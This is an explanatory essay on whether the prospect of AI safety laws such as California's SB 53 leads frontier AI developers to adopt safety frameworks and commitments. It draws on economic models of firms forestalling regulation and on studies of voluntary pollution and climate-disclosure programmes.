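# Does the threat of AI safety legislation change what AI developers do?

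## What counts as a safety commitment, and how to tell whether a bill caused it

AI safety legislation requires companies that build advanced AI to look for severe dangers in their models and guard against them. California, New York and the European Union have adopted such rules since 2024, after long public argument. Over the same years, the companies published their own safety policies, described new protections and changed how they release models, often without any legal duty. It is hard to tell how much of this they did because a law was coming or might come, since nobody has run a controlled study and only about a dozen frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have published such policies.

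Anthropic's response to a California law shows how hard it can be to tell what a bill caused. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Thirteen days later, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect and required large developers to publish such a document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out its plans for the law. The law clearly caused the document, but it is less clear whether it caused anything else. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the content grew out of practices it had followed for years, under a policy dating from 2023. Anthropic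 (2025) had also endorsed the bill that September, before the legislature's final vote, so it is odd to describe the legislation as a threat to the company.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it tests models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. California's SB 53 defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

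OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI tests whether its models have reached the threshold. If one has, the company promises security controls against theft of the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. It also promises not to release the model until deployment safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Developers typically reduce it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its output. At a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

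METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

A safety commitment is a public statement by a developer that it will do, or refrain from, something specific for safety. Frameworks contain many commitments, and companies make others in pledges to governments. The word "commitment" can mislead, because a company can rewrite its own policy. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its framework, and had warned there that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

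### Publishing, promising and doing

A threatened law might lead a company to publish a document, make the promises in it more specific, or change what it builds and releases. Publishing is usually the easiest of these. In an economic analysis of firms under threat of stricter disclosure rules, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) found that the firms mostly volunteer just enough information to deter regulation. If AI developers behave the same way, we would expect a new framework both from a company that means to change very little and from one that has changed a great deal.

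Specific promises are better evidence than vague ones. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast a principle, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. They were writing about regulation, but company promises also range from vague to specific, and most are closer to vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent; the median was 18 percent. These criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices already present among its peers would have scored 54 percent, so the field's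 youth does not explain the whole shortfall. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded the wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They concluded that it requests some evaluations and demands none, partly because the chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group. They also argued that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. The scale is more useful for comparing two versions of the same policy, where a change from "will" to "may" can matter more than several new pages.

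What a company does can differ from both what its documents say and what it promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators drawn from pledges that the Biden administration first secured in 2023. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a firm with excellent security but no public account of it would also have scored zero. Even a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI, at 83 percent, might have done the same things without signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report whether the pledge had led them to act differently.

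### The stages of a threat

A legislative threat is the prospect, as a company sees it, that a law will burden it. The threat grows with the law's likelihood and severity, and it can exist without a legislator issuing an ultimatum. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, defines threats more broadly, as any public or private word or act by which officials with regulatory power convey that they want conduct to change. He reasons that formal steps such as hearings and inquiries signal a stronger commitment to regulate than talk does, and so probably influence companies more.

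SB 53 went from introduction to force in under a year.

| Stage | SB 53 | What an unwilling company can still hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Idea in debate | From the 2024 veto of an earlier bill | That nobody introduces a bill |
| Bill | January 7, 2025 | Defeat or softer terms |
| Passed bill awaiting signature | Mid-September 2025 | A veto |
| Signed law with a deadline | September 29, 2025 | Repeal, delay or a federal rule that overrides it |
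| Law in force | January 1, 2026 | Light enforcement |

Until the governor signs a bill, a company may be forestalling, which means acting voluntarily to make a law less likely or weaker. After the signing, the usual motive is early compliance, which means doing in advance what the law will require. Anthropic's December document is an example of early compliance, so it provides little evidence of what the mere prospect of a law can do. The earliest stage is the hardest to identify. Schuett and colleagues note that American developers made their first voluntary commitments after several congressional hearings and a White House meeting, when the threat was little more than a topic of discussion.

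A veto can also return a threat to the stage of debate without ending it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, the 2024 predecessor of SB 53, as a stricter version that passed the legislature before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the group published its final report in June 2025, and the new, much narrower bill sought to carry out its recommendations. When Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) appeared on September 15, both houses had approved SB 53 by wide margins, but it was again unclear whether Newsom would sign.

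### Other reasons to make a commitment

Companies copy one another. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Coggins and colleagues observe that OpenAI cites documents by Meta and Anthropic to justify some of the principles in its 2025 text. Companies also promise governments that they will act by set dates. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025.

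Developers can add protections as their models become more capable, without any outside prompting. Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025 because its own policy required them for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. An incident such as a theft of model weights could also give a developer reason to tighten its security, whatever lawmakers were doing. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Business customers who build products on a model may inherit some of its legal risk and want assurances about it. Developers may also fear lawsuits under existing law, since a court could compare their precautions with those of their rivals.

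Some of these explanations may themselves be indirect effects of the threat of legislation. Coggins and colleagues raise the possibility that the Seoul pledges were partly an effort to avoid external regulation. If so, the threat worked through the summit deadline, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two was responsible. A single practice can also meet several obligations. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the Seoul pledge and a code of conduct from the G7 governments alongside both its compliance framework and its voluntary policy.

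### Four tests

The simplest check is whether the act followed the threat. This check is better at ruling out a bill as the cause than at confirming it. Anthropic's first framework appeared more than a year before SB 53 was introduced, so that bill did not produce it. Even when the act came after the threat, something else may have caused it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the dozen frameworks in 2025. That year the Seoul promise fell due, California debated and passed SB 53, and models improved quickly, so almost any of the explanations fits the dates. It can also be hard to tell when a threat began because, as Álvarez Ugarte stresses, officials often convey their wishes in private, where researchers cannot easily observe them.

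If a bill changes what companies do, the companies it would cover should act more than those it would not. SB 53 has clear thresholds for making this comparison. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. But lawmakers chose these thresholds to cover the largest and most capable companies, which also have the most staff, the most public scrutiny and the most dangerous models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six best performers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, and they share more than legal exposure. Small companies sometimes act too. Magic, a coding start-up, has a safety framework, perhaps because it expects to grow or wants to look like its larger rivals.

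With so few companies, chance alone can produce a large gap between those a bill would cover and those it wouldn't. Suppose a bill would cover eight of twelve companies, and six of those eight (75 percent) make a new safety commitment, compared with one of the other four (25 percent). If coverage made no difference and the seven commitments fell at random among the twelve companies, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still appear about 15 percent of the time. The evidence is even weaker if the companies copied one another, because their commitments are then not seven independent observations.

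The content of a commitment is better evidence that a bill influenced it, especially when it repeats an arbitrary detail from the bill. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with new laws, refers instead to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses (OpenAI, 2026). It also mentions autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Those figures and that list of crimes come from SB 53. But SB 53 was already in force by then, so the match doesn't show the effect of a pending bill, and it shows an effect only on wording.

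A general similarity between a company's framework and a bill is much weaker evidence that the bill caused the framework, because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also concludes that company frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. When a framework and a law both include thresholds, tests and security measures, this is partly because the law drew on earlier frameworks.

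Reversal is the most telling of the four tests when it happens. If a company weakens a commitment after the threat of legislation fades, its behavior can be compared with and without the threat. Anthropic came close to providing such a case in February 2026, when it restructured its policy and named "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. It also cited the ambiguity of its test results and the difficulty of meeting its strictest requirements alone, and did not say how much each reason mattered. The prospect of federal rules had receded by then, but SB 53, a state law, had come into force eight weeks earlier. A reversal test therefore has to specify whether it concerns federal or state legislation.

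Developers can copy each other in loosening commitments, just as they did in adopting frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, expressed concern that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A commitment that survives does not show that the threat of legislation was irrelevant, because withdrawing a promise damages a company's reputation and a safeguard may be cheap to keep once built. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, which makes retreats hard to tell from ordinary revision. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any material change to their compliance frameworks within 30 days and to justify it, though a company that keeps a separate voluntary policy may still be able to loosen that one quietly.

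## Why a company would act before a law exists

A company that may face a costly law can spend money now to make the law less likely, and this is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the amount spent. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost an AI developer 100 and has a 50 percent chance of passing. The developer can spend 10 to publish a safety framework that cuts the chance to 35 percent. Its expected loss from the law would fall from 50 to 35, a saving of 15, so it publishes. If the framework instead cut the chance from 10 percent to 7 percent, the saving would be only 3, and the developer would not publish. The law's severity matters as much as its likelihood. If the law would cost 500, the same cut from 10 percent to 7 percent would save 15, and the developer would publish.

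This arithmetic depends on the assumption that a framework makes a law less likely. Economists have explained why it might, mostly by studying firms that cut pollution more than the law required.

### How modest restraint can head off a law

Much of the later theory starts from a model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. They also tested it on data about toxic emissions in American states. The model has three stages:

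1. Firms choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily, which may be not at all.
2. Citizens, who buy the firms' products and also suffer from the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the law's strictness depends on how much each side spends.
3. The firms produce and sell their goods under whatever limits now apply.

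Citizens face a fixed cost to campaign, because they must first find out how pollution affects them, work out which rules would help and agree on a strategy. Maxwell and his co-authors assume that firms can organise at no cost, since firms are few and know what a rule would cost them.

The firms can predict what citizens will do. Citizens stay out of politics when the firms' voluntary cut in pollution benefits them at least as much as the total cut that a campaign would produce, after subtracting what they would spend on lobbying and their share of the organising cost. The firms can therefore offer less than the law would demand, as long as the difference isn't worth a campaign.

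If organising is very expensive, citizens will never campaign and the firms do nothing. As the cost falls, the firms have to offer more restraint. If it falls far enough, satisfying the citizens can cost more than fighting them, and the firms may give up on restraint and lobby instead. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warned governments against automatically subsidising consumer groups, because doing so could replace a cheap voluntary improvement with an expensive political fight.

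They also found that everyone can gain when firms head off a law. The firms must gain, or they would not have acted. Citizens gain if one side's lobbying does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. In that case, a campaign that starts after voluntary cuts ends with larger total cuts than one that starts from nothing, and citizens spend less on it. Campaigning is therefore a better option for citizens than it was before the firms acted. If they still choose not to campaign, they must be better off than if the firms had done nothing and they had fought for a law. Both sides also save the money they would have spent on lobbying.

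This result is weaker than it may sound. It compares voluntary restraint with the law that lobbying would have produced, which in the model is too lenient, partly because each citizen leaves the lobbying to others. It also assumes that firms cannot reverse their restraint. That is reasonable for a cleaner factory but much less so for a safety framework, which a company can rewrite once campaigners stop campaigning. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between AI developers who could pledge to act safely. The pledges improved safety, but developers who broke them in the model faced a penalty that slowed their progress, whereas a developer that loosens its own voluntary policy usually risks little more than bad publicity.

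### Does a likelier law bring more restraint?

In the opening example, the framework was worth more when the law was more likely. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that this is not always true. In their model, an environmental group can pay k to campaign for a law that would require a cut of M and would pass with probability ρ. If the industry has already made a voluntary cut of V, the group's expected gain from campaigning is ρ(M − V). The group won't campaign if this is no more than k, so the industry can prevent the campaign by setting V = M − k/ρ.

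A cut too small to stop the group from campaigning is wasted, so the industry either cuts just enough to prevent the campaign or does nothing. The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which the law would cost the industry 100 and campaigning costs the group a tenth of what the law is worth to it. As in the model, the industry's costs rise with the square of the cut.

| Chance that the bill passes if the group campaigns | Share of the law's demands the industry must meet to stop the campaign | Cost of doing so | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
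|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Act |
| 30% | 67% | 44 | 30 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Act |

When the law is unlikely to pass, a small gesture is enough to satisfy the group. When it is nearly certain to pass, the industry might as well do most of what it would require and avoid the rest. In between, satisfying the group is expensive and the bill may well fail, so the industry waits to see whether it passes. Lyon and Maxwell suggested that companies might therefore act voluntarily when an issue is new, do little for a while, and then act again as a law approaches.

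Companies may also misjudge how determined the campaigners are, and this too can either increase or reduce their restraint. In one of Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, greater uncertainty about the campaigners' costs raised the industry's best level of restraint from 64 to 74 percent of what the law would require. In another, where campaigning was cheaper, greater uncertainty lowered that level from 90 to 78 percent.

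How AI developers respond to a proposed law depends on how much they must concede to affect its chances of passing. If a safety framework can win over a few undecided legislators, even a small step helps the developer, and stronger threats should lead to more action. If only a large concession would satisfy the bill's supporters, developers might do nothing new while the bill is under debate, even though they take it very seriously.

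### When early action weakens the regulator

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, reached a less optimistic conclusion about the public's interest. They replaced the citizens with a regulator who wants what is best for society. The firm first acts on its own, then bargains with the regulator over a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, the regulator asks the legislature for a law and decides how hard to push for it. Pushing harder takes more resources but makes the bill more likely to pass.

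When a firm acts early, a law would add less, so the regulator has less reason to push for one. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and cost the firm 100, and that giving the bill a probability p of passing costs the regulator 100p². The regulator then does best to give the bill a 50 percent chance. If the firm first takes measures that are worth 60 to the public and cost it about 14, a law would add only 40, and the regulator's best choice falls to a 20 percent chance.

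If legislation is the regulator's only tool, the firm's early action still benefits the public. The expected benefit, net of the regulator's effort, rises from 25 to 64, largely because the firm's measures remain in place if the bill fails. But if the two sides negotiate first, the weaker threat of legislation improves the firm's bargaining position. Without early action, the firm expects to lose 50 if talks fail, so a tough regulator can get it to agree to a loss of up to 50. After early action, the firm expects to lose only about 31 and will refuse any larger loss.

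In this model, the firm acts before a negotiation only when doing so will get it a laxer agreement, so its early action always leaves the public worse off. The firm does this only when the regulator is a strong bargainer, because a weak one would give it a good deal anyway. The harm also depends on whether the regulator can affect the bill's chances of passing. When Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator influence only the strictness of the law, early action did not change social welfare.

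The harmful case is more like the White House pledges of 2023, which officials sought directly from companies, than a state senator's attempt to pass a bill. In both cases, though, early action by companies makes a law less likely.

### Four motives and what each predicts

A company that acts before a law exists may not be trying to stop the law. Any of four motives could lead it to publish the same framework, but what it does if the bill fails would depend on its motive.

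In the models so far, a company acts early to forestall a law. A company with this motive has no reason to do more than forestalling the law requires, as Suijs and Wielhouwer found in their model of disclosure. A company can also comply early so that it doesn't have to rush once the law passes.

A company may also want the law to be based on what it already does. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, models two competing firms whose regulator is about to set a minimum standard. If the higher-quality firm can commit to a level of quality before the regulator writes the rule, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. The public may still admire the firm for exceeding that standard.

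Finally, a company that already takes expensive precautions may want a law that imposes the same costs on its rivals, since voluntary action alone can't do that. Industries sometimes campaign for rules. Lyon (2003), in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions the Organic Trade Association's long, successful effort to obtain federal standards. Voluntary action can help by showing lawmakers that the precautions are affordable, which may lead to rules that favour that company, according to a commentary in the magazine *Resources*. But Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, pointed out that a firm that does a great deal voluntarily reveals that its costs are low and may become a target for strict enforcement if the law passes, so even a careful company has a reason to do only as much as its competitors.

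| Motive | Likely position on the bill | What the company does if the bill dies |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Opposes it or tries to soften it | Loosens expensive promises, unless another bill looks likely |
| Early compliance | Could be for or against | Stops work that only the bill required, but keeps what it has built |
| Supplying the template | Supports a law that resembles its own framework | Keeps the framework and promotes it to the next sponsor |
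| Imposing costs on rivals | Supports a law that binds its competitors | Seeks another law, and may relax precautions that rivals don't share |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and outsiders can't always tell which from its public position. Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 to supply the template, to bind rivals, or because it sincerely believed the rules were good.

Voluntary commitments made after a bill's defeat are also hard to interpret. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a broad tax on energy, and industry groups organised some 1,400 lobbies against it. The administration dropped the tax and that October announced a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) found no serious regulatory threat behind these programmes. Companies such as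 Johnson & Johnson joined because they received free software, technical advice and similar help. The government turned to voluntary programmes because it could not get a law, and companies' participation is little evidence of what they feared.

### What a company keeps after a veto

A company that acted only to prevent a law may still keep some of its measures after the bill fails. Suppose the developer in the opening example has paid 10 for its framework, the governor then vetoes the bill, and the chance of a new law is now 7 percent with the framework in place and 10 percent without it. The developer can't recover the 10, so it only has to decide whether to keep paying 2 for upkeep. Withdrawing the framework would save that 2 but raise the expected loss from a new law by 3, so the developer keeps it.

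A developer may drop a pause pledge when a law becomes less likely. Such a pledge is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its risks cannot be adequately reduced. Suppose a law would cost the developer 100 and the pledge costs 30, because honouring it might mean giving up sales. If the pledge cuts the chance of a law from 50 percent to 15 percent, it saves an expected 35 and is worth making. Once the chance has fallen to 10 percent, the pledge can save at most 10, so the developer drops it. A developer that values the pledge for its own sake, or fears the embarrassment of withdrawing it, may still keep it.

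With the same numbers, a document can outlast the threat that led the developer to write it. Assume that the framework always cuts the chance of a law by three tenths and that the pledge, considered separately, cuts it by seven tenths. The developer would write a framework only if the chance of a law was above 33 percent, but would keep an existing one until the chance fell below about 7 percent. It would keep the pledge only while the chance was above 43 percent. If a veto left the chance at 20 percent, the developer would keep its existing framework but would not write a new one.

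If companies published frameworks mainly to forestall legislation, they should have kept most of them after the veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024, but loosened or dropped the most burdensome promises. Counting how many companies still have frameworks would not reveal this change.

### One company pays and all benefit

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company that helps to avert it also helps its competitors. Suppose that a law has a 50 percent chance of passing and would cost each of five developers 100. Publishing a framework costs a developer 10 and lowers the law's chance by three percentage points. If all five publish, the chance falls to 35 percent, and each developer spends 10 to reduce its expected loss by 15. But its own framework accounts for only 3 of that 15, so each developer would rather leave publishing to the other four, and if they all reason this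 way, none of them publishes.

Maxwell and colleagues found that this free-riding makes heading off a law harder but not impossible. When modest restraint is enough to prevent one, each firm may know that the campaign will go ahead unless it does its part, which gives it a reason to contribute. In Fleckinger and Glachant's version with several firms and no negotiation, each firm does less as the number of firms grows.

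Some companies may do more than others to deter a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer studied two identical firms that could deter a disclosure rule by revealing more to investors. When regulation cost little to impose, the firms could often deter it only if one disclosed more than the other, which left the less open firm better off. They concluded that officials who encourage self-regulation may need only the market leaders to take part. Among AI developers, the largest companies would often bear most of a law's cost, so they have the most reason to act alone. A smaller company that publishes nothing may be just as worried about the law but content to let the leaders try to deter it.

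Companies can reduce free-riding by acting together, through an industry body or a joint pledge like the one made in Seoul. Maxwell and colleagues argued that competition law should let firms coordinate on restraint, because more of them would then act. Fleckinger and Glachant agreed for cases where the government can only legislate, but warned against coordination where it negotiates an agreement that every firm must accept. In those negotiations, the firm that has done the least sets the limit on what all the others will sign, so firms that could plan together would arrange for one of them to do nothing.

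## Evidence from other industries and from experiments

Economists have tested these ideas mostly on polluters, because data on pollution are available. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, many of which no law otherwise limited, so researchers can see when companies did more than the law required. They can't observe the threat of a law as directly, and each study needs a stand-in for it. The strength of each study's evidence depends on whether its stand-in measures a threat or something else that changed at the same time.

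### Toxic releases and the strength of local campaigners

Maxwell and colleagues tested their own model of forestalling, using membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in for the threat of a new law. Campaigners can organise more easily where many residents already belong to such groups, so companies there have more reason to fear a law. For each American state and each year from 1987 to 1992, the economists compared membership with the amount of 17 toxic chemicals released, relative to the value of goods shipped, by the seven industries that released the most. By their account, no law regulated these chemicals at the time, yet total releases fell by 40 percent.

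States with more members released less. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate about 5 percent below the average, and a typical state had about two members per thousand. This result is only just statistically significant by the usual test. The general downward trend was stronger. Regardless of membership, a state's release rate fell each year by about 9 percent of the average.

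Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who care about the environment may prefer to live in clean states. To deal with this, the economists predicted each state's conservation group membership from characteristics such as its education level and its 1988 presidential vote, and used the prediction in place of the real figure. This method works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through the conservation groups. That is doubtful, because a well-educated, Democratic-leaning state might also enforce its existing laws more strictly or attract cleaner factories.

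A separate comparison of changes over time is more persuasive, because lasting differences between states can't explain its result as easily. Among states that began with the same release rate, one extra member per thousand was associated with a further cut between 1987 and 1992 equal to about 11 percent of the average rate.

Even so, companies may have feared something other than legislation. The government first published the release data in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that the share prices of reporting companies fell that day, and that those whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Maxwell and colleagues take this as a sign that publicity had made regulation more likely, but investors could equally have been worried about lawsuits or lost customers.

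### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 programme. They didn't have to set a numerical target, and they could leave without penalty. In return they got certificates, favourable publicity and some technical advice. The EPA reported that the country had met the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

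At first the programme looked like a success. Maxwell and colleagues noted that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of all other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. They suggested that the EPA's decision to single out these chemicals had signalled that it might regulate them. In 1999 the economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon also credited the programme with significant cuts.

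Releases had been falling before the programme began, so researchers who do not allow for this will credit the programme with cuts that companies would have made anyway. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined manufacturers from 19 industry groups and concluded that the decline from 1991 to 1995 came from an independent trend. Innes and Sam (2008), who judged the programme effective, also described Vidovic and Khanna as finding that the effect reported in 1999 vanishes once the analysis allows for changes over time.

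Vidovic and Khanna returned to the question with data on individual plants. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) shows how much the simple averages depend on which companies or plants one counts.

| Group, 1991 to 1995 | Participants | Their cut in releases | Non-participants | Their cut in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies | 197 | 42.4% | 171 | 43.6% |
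| All companies in the EPA's data | 1,287 | 41.8% | 6,143 | 30.4% |
| Plants owned by the 197 participating companies | 126 | 46.3% | 1,908 | 42.8% |
| A larger sample of plants, whatever their owners had decided | 792 | 50.9% | 7,791 | 38.6% |

Participants did clearly better in the two larger groups. But plants with higher emissions were more likely to join, and they may also have had more cheap ways to cut them. Vidovic and Khanna adjusted for each plant's past emissions, size and location, and for the year. After these adjustments, joining made no statistically significant difference in the larger sample. In the main sample of 2,034 plants, it made no significant difference in two versions of the analysis but was associated with lower emissions in a third.

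These results are less conclusive than they sound. In the first version, the best estimate is that joining lowered a plant's emissions by about 43 percent, but the margin of error runs from a 75 percent cut to a 29 percent increase, so the study detected no effect in that sample but can't rule out a large one. Other economists, using different methods, have continued to find that the programme worked. Resources reviewed several voluntary programmes in 2007, including 33/50, and concluded that truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement was lacking.

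The studies cast doubt on the value of signing a voluntary pledge, but they provide little evidence on whether the prospect of regulation reduced pollution. If companies feared that the EPA would regulate the 17 chemicals, that fear applied to every plant that released them, whether or not it had joined the programme, so comparing participants with non-participants cancels out its effect. Adjusting for the year also removes it, along with every other influence that affected the whole country. Vidovic and Khanna point out that hazardous air pollutants came under regulation by the late 1990s, and that plants preparing for this would have cut some of the 17 chemicals regardless of the programme. Part of the "independent trend" may therefore have been early compliance with a different law.

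In the plant data, each additional government inspection was associated with emissions about 2 percent lower, which the researchers call weak evidence that plants were anticipating stricter rules. Higher Sierra Club membership in a state, a measure close to the one Maxwell and colleagues used, was associated with lower emissions in only one of the three main versions of the analysis, and only weakly.

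### Disclosure of climate plans

Publishing a safety framework is more like disclosing a climate plan than rebuilding a factory. Most research on climate disclosure uses data from the Carbon Disclosure Project (now CDP), a non-profit that surveys large companies every year on behalf of investors. It asks about their emissions and how they manage climate risks, and scores their answers out of 100 by how much they reveal. No law requires a company to reply.

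*Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies when American states threatened to regulate their industry, and when states threatened to regulate other industries. Companies were also more likely to disclose after shareholders filed resolutions against them or against others in their industry.

This spillover weakens comparisons between companies that a bill would cover and those it would not. If a bill aimed at the largest AI developers also leads smaller ones to publish frameworks, the two groups will look alike and the bill will appear to have had no effect.

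Lily Hsueh, an economist at Arizona State University, studied a threat of federal regulation. After Congress repeatedly failed to pass a climate law, President Obama turned to regulation, and in June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Hsueh examined the world's largest companies, the Fortune Global 500, from 2011 to 2015. She explained in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* that American and foreign companies had about the same average disclosure scores until 2013, but the American scores rose more sharply in 2014. In ASU News' *Contrary to popular belief, corporations often proactively address climate issues* (2025), she said that American companies had become close to 10 percent more likely than foreign ones to take part in the disclosure survey.

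Hsueh used the foreign companies to estimate what American companies would have done without the plan. This comparison is more convincing than most comparisons for the 33/50 programme, because the two groups had similar scores beforehand and the threat applied mainly to the American companies. It would still mislead if something else, such as greater pressure from investors, had affected American companies differently in 2014 and 2015. Hsueh controlled for company size, industry and the price of natural gas, which was making it cheaper to stop burning coal.

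Companies that already had a senior manager responsible for climate change responded most. Among companies that disclosed anything, those with such a manager scored about 14 points higher than those without one after the EPA proposed the plan. They had an advantage of about 5 points anyway, so about 9 points appeared with the plan. *Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat* (Hsueh, 2019) found this pattern regardless of a company's home country. This makes the pattern harder to attribute to an American rule, since companies everywhere were also preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference. It may show only that companies disclose more readily when they already employ someone who can do the work.

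The Clean Power Plan would have required power plants to emit less carbon dioxide, but the response that Hsueh measured was that companies in many industries told investors more about their emissions, which was much cheaper. An earlier study, *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms* (Stanny, 2013), followed the large American companies in the S&P 500 index from 2006 to 2008. More of them answered the survey each year, but many did not reveal how much they emitted or how they calculated it. Stanny considered this consistent with companies disclosing the minimum.

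### When the threat recedes

The Clean Power Plan never took effect. Opponents challenged it in court, and the Trump administration then moved to replace it. By 2023, close to two-thirds of the S&P 500 still took part in voluntary climate disclosure, which suggests that the rule was not companies' only reason for disclosing their climate plans. Hsueh told ASU News that voluntary disclosure left them well prepared when California made climate disclosure compulsory, and that more than a dozen large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Salesforce, endorsed the state's rules.

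Companies may have kept disclosing their emissions voluntarily because it cost them little, but the threat of regulation had not disappeared either. European rules on climate reporting were becoming stricter, California was considering its own, and investors and customers kept asking for the information. A company that expected to have to disclose its emissions somewhere had little reason to stop doing so voluntarily.

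Emissions seem to have been easier to reverse. *The Political Carbon Cycle* (2024) matched two decades of American state governors with data on corporate emissions and found that emissions rise after Republicans win close elections. Luck plays a large part in close elections, so states where the Republican narrowly won should otherwise be much like states where the Republican narrowly lost. A later difference in emissions therefore probably results from the election.

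The article concludes that voluntary corporate pledges to reduce pollution have limited effect and may not be enough while about half of state governors are sceptical of efforts to limit climate change. It recommends mandatory disclosure of emissions, so that investors can put pressure on managers regardless of who is governor.

However, a new governor affects both the odds of future legislation and how strictly the state enforces existing laws. A company may pollute more because it expects fewer inspections. The study therefore shows that companies respond to the politics of regulation as a whole, but it can't isolate their response to bills that might pass.

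Together, this study and Hsueh's work fit the earlier prediction that companies keep a document after a threat fades but give up restraint that costs them more. The fit is loose because the two studies cover different companies and levels of government.

### Does voluntary action reduce the demand for a law?

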